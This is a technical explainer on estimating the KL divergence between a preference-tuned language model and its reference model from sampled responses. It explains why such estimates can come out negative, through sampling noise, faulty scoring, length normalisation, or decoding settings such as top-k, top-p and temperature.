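# Estimating KL divergence from sampled generations after preference fine-tuning, and why the estimate can turn negative

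## What is being estimated, and how do sampled generations give an estimate?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Developers who tune a language model on human preferences use it to report how far the tuned model has drifted from the original. Nobody can compute it exactly for modern language models, so developers estimate it by having the tuned model generate responses, comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to each response, and averaging the comparisons. This average can be negative, and training logs sometimes show negative values. Anyone reading the log then has to find out whether chance, a fault in the measurement or something about the model itself is the cause.

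### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For a prompt x and whatever tokens have come so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. One special token ends the response. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, write the probability of a whole response in the standard way, as a product over its tokens. For a response y of T tokens,

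π(y|x) = π(y_1|h_1) · π(y_2|h_2) · … · π(y_T|h_T),

where h_t is the context at position t: the prompt together with all tokens of the response before that position. A model is then simply a probability distribution over all finite strings of tokens, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define it that way.

The term "policy" and its symbol π come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the actions are tokens. The tuned policy π is the model after preference fine-tuning, and the reference policy π_ref is the fixed model from which tuning started. Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A KL figure is therefore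 hard to interpret without knowing which reference was used.

### Two ways of tuning on preferences

Preference data consist of prompts with two responses each, one of which a judge preferred. Write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model r(x, y), a network that gives each response a score, to these comparisons. The fit usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, under which y_w wins with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. They then train the policy to maximise

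E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

the mean reward of the policy's own responses minus a penalty for drift, with β as the price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and that it also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, which accompanies the company's TRL training library, describes what an unpenalised policy may produce: text full of exclamation marks or emojis, because the reward model happens to score it highly.

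Training code applies the penalty one response at a time. It gives the policy a reward of r(x, y) − β · (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)) and maximises this reward with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The expression in brackets is the log-ratio of the response.

Lambert's chapter still describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026, but Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the book's companion course, reports that the penalty is disappearing from recipes for tool-using agents, with GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples. People continue to measure the KL without the penalty. One training run in the lecture has β = 0 but logs the KL because a very large value usually points to a bug or a broken model.

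Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known maximiser of the penalised objective,

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

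Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses and so expensive to estimate that the formula looks useless. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference log Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy under training in place of π_opt leaves a loss that needs nothing except log-probabilities:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β · log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ],

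where the mean runs over the preference pairs. The quantity β · log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward of a response.

The implicit reward is thus β times the log-ratio that a KL estimate averages. But DPO evaluates the log-ratio on stored responses, which typically come from the starting model or some other model, rather than on fresh samples from π. Its loss also depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The implicit rewards in a DPO log therefore don't estimate KL(π‖π_ref). DPO generates no responses during training, so anyone who wants the KL has to measure it separately.

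Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describes the KL distance in DPO as set by β, which is true of the ideal solution π_opt. The distance an actual run reaches has to be measured. Rafailov and colleagues measured it on a task of writing positive film reviews. They made 22 training runs with several methods, evaluated each policy every 100 steps, and recorded its mean reward and mean KL from the reference. Their finding that DPO obtains more reward than PPO at the same KL depends on those measurements.

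### The divergence, and why it cannot be negative

For one prompt, the reverse KL is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

with the sum running over every possible response. The forward KL is

KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · log [π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)].

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The reverse KL, which is the usual RLHF penalty, weights each response by how often the tuned policy produces it, so it is large when the tuned policy often generates text that the reference rarely generates. The forward KL weights responses by the reference's frequencies, so it is large when the tuned policy rarely generates text that the reference often generates.

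Papers use the names "forward" and "reverse" KL inconsistently. According to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026), the names refer only to the order of the two distributions when one is fixed and the other is being optimised. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(π_ref‖π), the opposite of the convention here. Checking which model generated the text is safer than relying on the name.

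The proof that KL is never negative takes a few lines. For every u > 0, log u ≤ u − 1, because the straight line u − 1 touches the logarithm at u = 1 and lies above it everywhere else. Take a response with π(y|x) > 0 and put u = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x). Then

log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = −log u ≥ 1 − π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x).

Multiply by π(y|x) and sum over all such responses:

KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ Σ_y π(y|x) − Σ_y π_ref(y|x) ≥ 1 − 1 = 0.

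The first sum is one and the second is at most one. Equality requires u = 1 for every response, so the two distributions must be identical. Exchanging π and π_ref proves the same for the forward KL. This result is Gibbs' inequality.

The argument applies only to the complete sum, with the weights π(y|x). The log-ratio of a single response can still be negative, and it is whenever the reference gives that response more probability than the tuned policy does. Such responses always exist once the two models differ, because each model's probabilities add up to one, and a policy that raises the probability of some responses has to lower it for others. The policy will usually still generate those others from time to time.

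The complete sum has too many terms to compute. Amini and colleagues note that it has one term for each finite string, and so infinitely many. A length limit hardly helps. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^249 different sequences at 53 tokens, the default response length in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) gives this combinatorial growth as the reason why reinforcement learning on language models relies on samples. Schulman's (2020) blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*, whose labels for the estimators became standard, adds that code is simpler when it stores one log-probability per sample instead of a whole distribution.

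### From a sum to an average

A sum with weights π(y|x) is a mean over responses drawn from π, and a sample can estimate a mean. Draw M responses y(1), …, y(M) independently from π for the prompt x and compute

k1 = (1/M) · Σ_m [ log π(y(m)|x) − log π_ref(y(m)|x) ].

This is the plain Monte Carlo estimator, which Schulman labelled k1. Each term has the expected value Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which is the reverse KL by definition. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so E[k1] = KL(π‖π_ref) for every M, including M = 1. k1 is therefore unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions of the measurement.

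The responses must be sampled from π, because the sum in the derivation weights each response by π(y|x). The first log-probability must also come from the same π, because π is the numerator of the log-ratio. The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a related estimator, includes the same warning, that the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities enter the formula.

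Both conditions are easy to break without noticing. Hugging Face's FAQ reports that pure sampling generally works fine, but truncated sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before drawing, can make the KL estimate negative. The second condition fails when one program generates the responses and another scores them with slightly different probabilities. More samples do not help in either case, because the average converges to a quantity other than KL(π‖π_ref), and the proof above does not rule out a negative value for that quantity.

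### Tokens, responses and prompts

Taking logarithms turns the product over tokens into a sum, so the log-ratio of a response splits into one term per token:

log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t|h_t)/π_ref(y_t|h_t)].

Suppose a response has two tokens. The tuned policy gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, and the reference gives 0.6 to each. The token terms are log(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 and log(0.9/0.6) = 0.405, which add up to 0.223. The whole response has probability 0.45 under the tuned policy and 0.36 under the reference, and log(0.45/0.36) is also 0.223.

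The divergence splits in the same way. Hold the context h_t fixed and average the token term over next tokens drawn from π. The result is the KL between the two next-token distributions in that context. Averaging over the contexts as well gives what is known as the chain rule for KL, which Tang and Munos state for language models:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σ_t KL( π(·|h_t) ‖ π_ref(·|h_t) ) ],

where the mean runs over responses that π generates. The plain estimator uses only the one sampled token at each position, while the exact token-level estimator computes the whole inner KL there.

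KL tends to grow with response length because the per-token terms add up, so a reported value needs to specify whether it is per token or per response. Amini and colleagues measured 6.76 nats per response for a GPT-2 model tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews. This means that the tuned model gives its own generations e^6.76, or about 860, times the probability that the reference model gives them, taking the geometric mean over generations.

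Hugging Face's FAQ recommends keeping the KL between 0 and 10, and TRL also sums the token terms over the response. The FAQ's settings cap responses at 32 tokens, so a KL of 10 nats is an average of at least 0.3 nats per token. Over a 1,000-token response, 10 nats would average 0.01 per token, a much smaller change at each step.

A figure in nats per token is ambiguous. It can be the total log-ratio of all responses divided by their total number of tokens, or the average of each response's log-ratio divided by its own length. For a 10-token response with log-ratio 1 and a 100-token response with log-ratio 20, the first method gives 21/110 ≈ 0.19 and the second gives (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. With enough samples, the first method approaches the KL per response divided by the mean length, so its limit cannot be negative. The second method gives short and long responses equal weight, so it does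 not estimate a rescaled KL, and the proof that KL is non-negative does not cover it.

For more than one prompt, Oyama and colleagues define the KL between two models as the mean of the per-prompt KL over a distribution of prompts that both models share. This mean is non-negative because each per-prompt KL is, and one sampled response per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of it. Its value depends on the choice of prompts. The 6.76 reported by Amini and colleagues is a mean over 512 openings of film reviews, each two to eight tokens long, with 4,000 generations per opening. The same two models would give a different value on questions about programming.

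### The computation, step by step

In code the estimate looks like this.

1. Let the tuned policy generate at least one response to each prompt, sampling from its unaltered probabilities.
2. Run the prompt and the response through the tuned policy once more, this time without sampling. At each position the model outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a log-softmax converts the scores into log-probabilities. Keep the one that belongs to the token that actually comes next.
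3. Do the same with the reference policy, on exactly the same tokens.
4. Subtract the reference's log-probability from the tuned policy's at each position, and set the result to zero wherever the token belongs to the prompt or to padding.
5. Sum over the tokens of each response. This gives one log-ratio per response.
6. Average over responses and prompts.

Lambert's textbook chapter sketches this in about ten lines of code but leaves out the masking in step 4. In many libraries, the generated sequence still contains the prompt, so an unmasked sum includes log-ratios for the prompt tokens. These do not belong in the estimate because the tuned policy did not generate the prompt.

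TRL's PPO trainer uses k1 by default and logs the policy's drift from the reference as "objective/kl". It also logs "policy/approxkl_avg", which is easy to confuse with "objective/kl" but measures the difference between consecutive versions of the policy during training.

### An example with three responses

Consider a prompt that allows only three responses, A, B and C.

| Response | π_ref | π | Log-ratio | π × log-ratio |
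|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.288 | −0.1295 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.154 | 0.0540 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.1386 |

The last column adds up to the reverse KL, 0.0631 nats. The forward KL is slightly smaller, 0.057 nats. A is still the most common response after tuning, but tuning made it less likely, so its log-ratio is negative even though the KL is positive.

An estimate from a single generation is −0.288 with probability 0.45, 0.154 with probability 0.35 and 0.693 with probability 0.20. The mean of these outcomes is the true KL, but none of them equals it, and the most likely one has the wrong sign. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that replacing negative KL estimates with zero at single token positions makes them biased. Doing the same here raises the mean of the single-generation estimate to 0.193, three times the true value. Schulman's k2 and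 k3 use different formulas that avoid negative values.

Averaging over more generations narrows the spread of the estimates, but an estimate can still be negative. Ten generations with five As, three Bs and two Cs give an estimate of 0.041. With six As, three Bs and one C, the estimate is −0.057, even though the sample is ordinary and every response is scored correctly.

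## How far below zero can the estimate fall when the samples are exact?

An average over ten generations from the three-response policy has a 35% chance of being negative, calculated by enumerating every possible sample. How often chance alone makes the estimate negative depends on the size of the drift and the number of responses.

### The Gaussian model

Amini and colleagues give the variance of the plain estimator as the variance of one log-ratio divided by M, the number of responses. We can get the variance of one log-ratio from a simple model in which ℓ, the log-ratio of a response from π, is normally distributed with mean KL and variance v. This is plausible for long responses, because ℓ is then a sum of many small token terms.

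The variance v is not free. If π can generate everything that the reference can, the mean of π_ref/π over the tuned policy's own responses is

E[e^(−ℓ)] = Σ_y π(y|x) · π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) = 1.

For a normal variable with mean KL and variance v, the same mean equals e^(−KL + v/2). This is one only if v = 2·KL. The average of M log-ratios therefore has mean KL and standard deviation √(2·KL/M), and

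P(k1 < 0) = Φ(−√(M·KL/2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

With a KL of 0.005 nats and 100 responses, the formula gives a probability of Φ(−0.5), or about 31%, that the estimate is negative. With a KL of 0.5 and 10 responses, the probability is about 6%. It depends only on the product M·KL. Reducing it to 1% requires a product of about 10.8, which means about 2,200 responses at a KL of 0.005 or about 22 at a KL of 0.5.

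The model holds exactly in Schulman's example with two normal distributions and reasonably well elsewhere. For the three-response policy, it predicts that the average of ten responses will be negative 29% of the time, and the true figure is 35%. Amini and colleagues' film-review model had a KL of 6.76 nats, and their estimate from one response to each of 512 prompts had a standard deviation of 0.16, which matches the predicted √(2·6.76/512). Re, Ghosh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a policy they trained themselves in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026). They found a KL of 6.69 and a single-response standard deviation of 3.32, compared with the model's prediction of 3.66.

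In Amini and colleagues' measurement, zero lies about 42 standard deviations below the mean, so sampling noise could not explain a negative value there. Negative estimates are common where the drift is small, as in the first steps of training, runs where a high β keeps the policy close to the reference, and comparisons of neighbouring checkpoints.

Negative estimates are also small in magnitude. For a fixed number of responses, a larger KL widens the spread of the estimate but also raises its mean, and beyond some point the higher mean outweighs the wider spread. Under the Gaussian model, the estimate from M responses has at most a 1% chance of falling below −2.7/M, whatever the KL. For 100 responses, that bound is −0.027.

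### A limit that needs no Gaussian assumption

A similar limit holds for any pair of models. Let S be the sum of the log-ratios of all M responses, so that e^(−S) is the product of the M ratios π_ref/π. By the calculation above, each ratio has a mean of at most one under π, and less than one if the reference can generate responses that π never does. The responses are independent given their prompts, so the product also has a mean of at most one.

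Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most one reaches a level c with probability at most 1/c. Setting c = e^t gives

P(S ≤ −t) ≤ e^(−t).

This bound doesn't depend on the KL, the length of the responses, or the number of responses M. For any M, the sum S falls to −4.6 or lower with probability at most 1%, and to −6.9 or lower with probability at most 0.1%. The average is S/M, so how far below zero it can plausibly fall shrinks in proportion to 1/M.

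Suppose that 200 responses have an average log-ratio of −0.05 nats. The log-ratios then sum to −10. If the samples and scoring are correct, the probability of a sum that low is at most e^(−10), which is less than one in 20,000. A fault in the samples or the scoring is by far the better explanation. With only 8 responses, the same average gives a sum of −0.4 and a bound of 67%, which is no evidence of a fault.

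This argument is standard in statistics. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis being tested is true, and gives the likelihood ratio as its first example. The product of independent e-values is also an e-value, and rejecting the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α gives a false alarm with probability at most α. Here the hypothesis is that the responses came from π and that the scores are the true log-probabilities under π and π_ref. The e-value is e^(−S), which is large when the responses are much more likely under the reference model than under the tuned policy.

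Information theory has an equivalent result about compression. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the probability of compressing fair coin tosses by more than k bits is below 2^(−k), whatever the code. A log-ratio of −10 nats means that a code built from π_ref would make the text 10 nats, or about 14 bits, shorter than a code built from the distribution that generated it. The same bound applies to this reduction in length when the text is sampled from a language model.

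Markov's inequality usually gives a conservative bound. *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024) notes that it is exact only for a statistic that takes just two values, zero and the threshold. Log-ratios of language models are not distributed this way. Under the Gaussian model, the probability of a sum of −10 or lower is at most 0.000004, about a tenth of the general bound. A sum slightly above the threshold can therefore still be worth investigating.

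### Using the limit as a test

Training logs usually show averages, so the first step is to multiply the average by the number of responses behind it. If the result is −t, the bound is e^(−t). Several conditions have to hold for the bound to apply:

- As for k1 itself, the responses must be samples from π, and the scores must come from the same π.
- The sum must cover every response token and no prompt tokens. Cutting all responses off at a fixed length does no harm, because the truncated texts have a proper distribution of their own. Throwing away the responses that hit the limit does.
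- Nobody may have selected the responses by reward, by length or by the log-ratio itself.
- Each term must be the log-ratio of a whole response, not divided by its length.

The bound holds for any set of prompts, because the mean of π_ref/π is at most one for each prompt separately. The prompts can be hand-picked, and many responses can come from the same prompt.

People often watch a log as it grows and stop when something looks odd, which inflates the rate of false alarms with ordinary p-values but not with the product of likelihood ratios. Ramdas and Wang show that this product is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value whatever has happened so far. By Ville's inequality, an extension of Markov's inequality, the probability that the running sum ever falls to −t is therefore at most e^(−t). This holds even if the policy changes from step to step, provided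 that each batch is scored with the version that generated it. *Safe Testing* (2019) adds that the inverted ratio is a martingale under the other hypothesis, so the same bound holds for forward KL estimates from the reference's responses.

The test does not allow searching a finished log for its worst stretch. Ramdas and Wang say that reporting the best batch out of several invalidates every method, including theirs. Someone who tests each of 1,000 batches separately needs a stricter threshold. Requiring a sum of −11.5 or lower in a single batch limits the probability of any false alarm in the whole log to about 1% at most, because 1,000 · e^(−11.5) is about 0.01.

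A broken pipeline can also pass the test. If the true KL is 5 nats per response and a scoring error subtracts 1, the estimate is a plausible 4. The test catches a fault only when the fault subtracts more than the true KL, so it works best on nearly identical models. Scoring the outputs of a policy that has taken only a few training steps is therefore a useful check. If a fault moves the mean log-ratio there to −0.05, the expected sum reaches −4.6 after about 92 responses.

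### Dividing by length

Dividing each response's log-ratio by its own length and then averaging over responses gives a per-token figure that can be negative with any number of samples, even when sampling and scoring are correct.

Take a prompt with two possible responses, one of a single token and one of ten.

| Response | Tokens | π_ref | π | Log-ratio | Log-ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
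| Short | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.182 | −0.182 |
| Long | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.022 |

The KL is the mean of the log-ratios under π, 0.5 · (−0.182) + 0.5 · 0.223 = +0.020. The mean of the last column is −0.080, because division shrinks the positive term by a factor of ten and leaves the negative one unchanged. Taking more samples only brings the estimate closer to −0.080. Two hundred of these normalised values would add up to about −16, and applying the e^(−t) bound to them would raise a false alarm.

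An identity shows when this can happen. Let T be the length of a response, c the mean of 1/T over the tuned policy's responses, and c_ref the mean of 1/T over the reference's responses. Then

E[ℓ/T] = c · [D + log(c/c_ref)],

where D is the KL between the two response distributions after each response's weight has been multiplied by 1/T and the weights rescaled to add up to one. D cannot be negative, so the whole expression is negative only if c is smaller than c_ref. In other words, the tuned policy must have moved towards longer responses. In the example c is 0.55, c_ref is 0.64 and D is 0.006, which gives 0.55 · (0.006 − 0.152) = −0.080. Tuning that shortens responses has the opposite effect and inflates the figure. If the reference probabilities in the table were swapped, the KL would still be 0.020, but the normalised mean would be +0.102.

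Preference tuning often lengthens responses, so this matters in practice. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) examines DPO's dependence on length. One remedy it considers divides the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses by their respective lengths inside the DPO loss, then multiplies the margin by the average of the two lengths to restore its scale. Another samples the same number of tokens from each response and sums the log-ratios over only those tokens. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which covers a method for training a model against a teacher model, also favours a mean over tokens, because a penalty summed over tokens can push the policy towards short outputs.

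Those are sensible reasons for choosing a training loss, but they do not make the normalised log-ratio an estimate of the KL. *Distill Where the Student Goes* also averages a different quantity, the full KL between next-token distributions at each position. None of these terms can be negative, so their mean can't be either. The mean can be negative when it is taken over the log-ratios of single sampled tokens, whose negative values have to be offset by positive values in other responses.

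Pooling all tokens before dividing avoids the problem. In the example, the pooled estimate approaches 0.020/5.5 = 0.0037. It has the same sign as the plain estimate in every sample, and its numerator is the sum S used in the test. Because it is a ratio of two averages, it has a small bias in finite samples. Re and colleagues use such a ratio for word frequencies and note that the bias vanishes as the sample grows.

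### Standard errors

The e^(−t) bound can show that a measurement is broken, but a sound measurement still needs an error bar. With one response to each of n independently chosen prompts, the standard error is the standard deviation of the n log-ratios divided by √n. With J responses per prompt, the same formula applies to the n per-prompt means of the log-ratios.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of such an estimate into two parts. The formula was written for benchmark scores but carries over to log-ratios:

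Var(k1) = (V_between + V_within/J) / n.

V_between is the variance of the true KL across prompts, and V_within is the average variance of the log-ratio among responses to the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise, respectively. Sampling more responses to the same prompts reduces only the prediction noise.

For the film-review model, V_within is about 11, the square of Re and colleagues' standard deviation of 3.32. For illustration, we assume that the KL has a standard deviation of 2 nats across prompts, so V_between is 4.

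| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 512 | 0.17 |
| 512 | 10 | 5,120 | 0.10 |
| 512 | 4,000 | 2,048,000 | 0.09 |
| 5,120 | 1 | 5,120 | 0.05 |

For a given number of responses, the error is smallest with one response to each of many prompts. Going from 10 responses per prompt to 4,000 barely reduces the error. When the drift is small, the choice between new prompts and more responses per prompt matters less, because V_within is about 2·KL, while V_between is about KL² if the KL varies between prompts by roughly its own size. At a KL of 0.005, nearly all the noise comes from the responses, and a second response to the same prompt is almost as good as a response to a new one.

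If we ignore differences between prompts, reducing the standard error to 10% of the KL takes about 200/KL responses. That is 400 responses at a KL of 0.5 nats and 40,000 at 0.005 nats. For very small drifts, reporting an upper bound on the KL may be more sensible than trying to estimate it precisely.

A common mistake is to compute the standard error as if all M responses were independent. In the second row of the table, this would give 0.05 instead of 0.10. Miller found a larger discrepancy on a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, offers clustered standard errors to avoid this mistake.

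Which noise to count depends on the purpose of the measurement. The 0.16 that Amini and colleagues report measures noise across repetitions with the same 512 prompts, so it can help judge whether chance could have made an estimate on those prompts negative. A claim about the model's drift on film reviews in general also has to account for variation between prompts. Miller and Wang both recommend comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts and computing the standard error from the prompt-by-prompt differences, which cancels the variation that the checkpoints share.

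The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred data points. Log-ratios need extra care because their distribution can be skewed. The e^(−t) bound keeps large negative values rare, but no similar bound applies to large positive ones. If a few rare responses with very large log-ratios account for much of the KL, a small sample will probably miss them, and both the KL estimate and its standard error will be too low.

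The bootstrap is an alternative that does not assume a normal distribution. Each repetition draws n prompts with replacement from the original n, keeps all of their responses, and recomputes the estimate. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average over many prompts but useful for more complicated estimators. The pooled per-token figure is one of those, since each repetition has to recompute both the total log-ratio and the total number of tokens. Re and colleagues also resample whole prompts for their intervals. Resampling cannot add rare responses that the original sample lacks, so the bootstrap does not make up for a sample that is too small.

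Lowering the sampling temperature would make the responses less varied and the error bars narrower. Miller advises against this for benchmark scores, and it is worse for a KL estimate because the responses would no longer come from π.

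## How do decoding settings make the estimate negative on average?

Before sampling each token, text-generation software often applies decoding settings that reshape the model's next-token distribution or remove tokens from it. The responses then come from a generating distribution μ that differs from the model's own distribution π. If the log-ratios still use π, the estimate has a systematic error, and a short identity gives its size.

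### The mismatch identity

The log-ratio of any response that μ can generate splits into two parts:

log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = log [μ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − log [μ(y|x)/π(y|x)].

Averaging both sides over responses drawn from μ gives

E[k1] = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π),

provided that both divergences are finite. With μ = π, the last term is zero and the reverse KL remains. In every other case the expected estimate is negative exactly when μ is closer to the reference policy than to the tuned one, with closeness measured by KL from μ. More samples only bring the average nearer to that negative value. In the extreme case where the reference itself wrote the responses, the identity gives −KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive.

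The identity also implies that the expected estimate cannot fall below −KL(μ‖π), because KL(μ‖π_ref) is at least zero. If the decoder barely changes the tuned policy's distribution, the expected estimate can therefore be only slightly negative.

In the earlier example, the policy has three possible responses, which we can treat as single tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2 it keeps A and B, which have probabilities 0.45 and 0.35, and divides both by 0.80. This gives the sampling distribution μ = (0.5625, 0.4375, 0). KL(μ‖π_ref) is 0.129 and KL(μ‖π) is 0.223, so the expected estimate is −0.094, while the true KL is +0.063. The expected estimate is negative because the sampler never produces C, whose probability doubled in tuning and whose log-ratio is by far the largest. After 49 responses the expected sum of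 log-ratios is below −4.6, and exact samples reach a sum that low with probability at most 1%.

### Top-k, top-p and greedy decoding

Many decoders keep a set S of tokens and rescale, so that μ = π/π(S) on S, where π(S) is the total probability of the kept tokens. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the consequence for top-k sampling: the ratio of a token's full-vocabulary probability to its sampling probability equals the kept mass and cannot exceed one. KL(μ‖π) is therefore simply −log π(S). Rescaling the reference over the same set S, and calling the result π_ref,S, turns the identity into

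E[k1] = KL(μ‖π_ref,S) + log [π(S)/π_ref(S)].

The KL on the right measures how much tuning changed the relative probabilities of the kept tokens, and cannot be negative. The logarithm is negative whenever the reference puts more probability on the kept set than the tuned policy does. In the example, the sum is 0.0234 + log(0.80/0.90) = 0.0234 − 0.1178 = −0.0944.

Hugging Face's FAQ lists top-k sampling as one cause of negative KL. It explains that a model that smooths out its distribution gives the top tokens less probability than the reference does, but the sampler still selects them.

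Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set S of most probable tokens whose total probability, π(S), is at least p. The expected estimate therefore cannot fall below log p per token, which is −0.051 for p = 0.95. Top-k sampling has no comparable lower bound. If a policy spreads its probability almost evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the top 50 hold about 0.1% of it, so log π(S) is about −6.9.

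Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it is top-k sampling with k = 1. In the example it always returns A, so the estimate is always −0.288. Repeating the measurement on this prompt gives a standard error of zero, but only because the output never changes, so the zero is not evidence that the estimate is precise.

Small differences in kept mass add up over long responses. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) reports a mean kept mass of 0.99 per token for a model with two billion parameters, sampled with top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. Suppose the tuned policy keeps 0.990 at every position and the reference would keep 0.991 on the same tokens. The logarithm of their ratio then contributes about −0.001 per token, or about −1 nat over 1,000 tokens. The estimate is negative unless tuning changed the proportions among the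 kept tokens enough to add more than 1 nat.

### Temperature, and why flat policies are exposed

Sampling at temperature T divides the model's scores by T before the softmax, so μ is proportional to π^(1/T) at each position. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens more probable and improbable tokens less probable, but removes none of them. At T = 1, the derivative of the expected log-ratio with respect to 1/T is the covariance, under π, between a token's log-ratio and its log-probability. If tuning reduced the probability of the tokens that are still most probable under the tuned policy, this covariance is negative, and a small decrease in temperature lowers the estimate.

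Such a policy is flatter than its reference, as in the three-response example, where tuning moved probability from the common response A to the rarer B and C. Swapping π and π_ref gives a policy that is sharper than its reference. The table shows the expected estimate for both policies.

| Decoder | Flatter tuned policy | Sharper tuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all tokens (true KL) | 0.063 | 0.057 |
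| Temperature 1.5 | 0.101 | −0.010 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.019 | 0.122 |
| Temperature 0.5 | −0.032 | 0.180 |
| Top-2 | −0.094 | 0.140 |
| Greedy | −0.288 | 0.288 |

For the flatter policy, the estimate turns negative when the temperature falls to about 0.61. At 0.7 it is still positive but understates the drift by 70%, and the error would not be apparent from the log. For the sharper policy, the estimate is twice the actual drift at temperature 0.7 and five times the actual drift with greedy decoding. In this example, the sharper policy gives a negative estimate only when the sampling temperature is above 1.

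Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports a result that fits the right-hand column. OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code divides the scores by the sampling temperature when it computes log-probabilities. In an informal test of a reimplementation without that division, the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse. An inflated estimate would explain part of this, but leaving out the division also changes the training updates, so some of the extra KL may have been real drift.

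### Minimum lengths and padding

A minimum-length rule forbids the end token until the response has reached a set number of tokens. This is truncation with S equal to every token except the end token. At each position before the minimum, the logarithm in the truncation formula becomes

log [(1 − π(end))/(1 − π_ref(end))],

where π(end) is the probability of stopping there. It is negative when the tuned policy is more inclined to stop than the reference. Suppose that tuning raises the probability of stopping from 0.1 to 0.2 at each of 50 such positions and leaves the proportions among the other tokens unchanged. Each position then contributes log(0.8/0.9) = −0.118, and the 50 together contribute −5.9 nats. As π(end) approaches one, the contribution has no lower limit.

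Two versions of Hugging Face's explanation contradict each other. In Hugging Face's FAQ, the model gives the end token a very low probability and all other tokens very high ones. In the version quoted in a forum thread, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, the end token has a high probability and the rest have low ones. The formula supports the forum version, because a model that behaves as the FAQ describes would give the generated tokens more probability than the reference does, which raises the estimate.

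Forcing responses to a fixed length doesn't necessarily bias the estimate. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's 2019 code sampled from the whole vocabulary and continued past any end token until the response reached the set length. Every token still came from π, so the average log-ratio estimates the KL divergence between the two models' fixed-length continuations.

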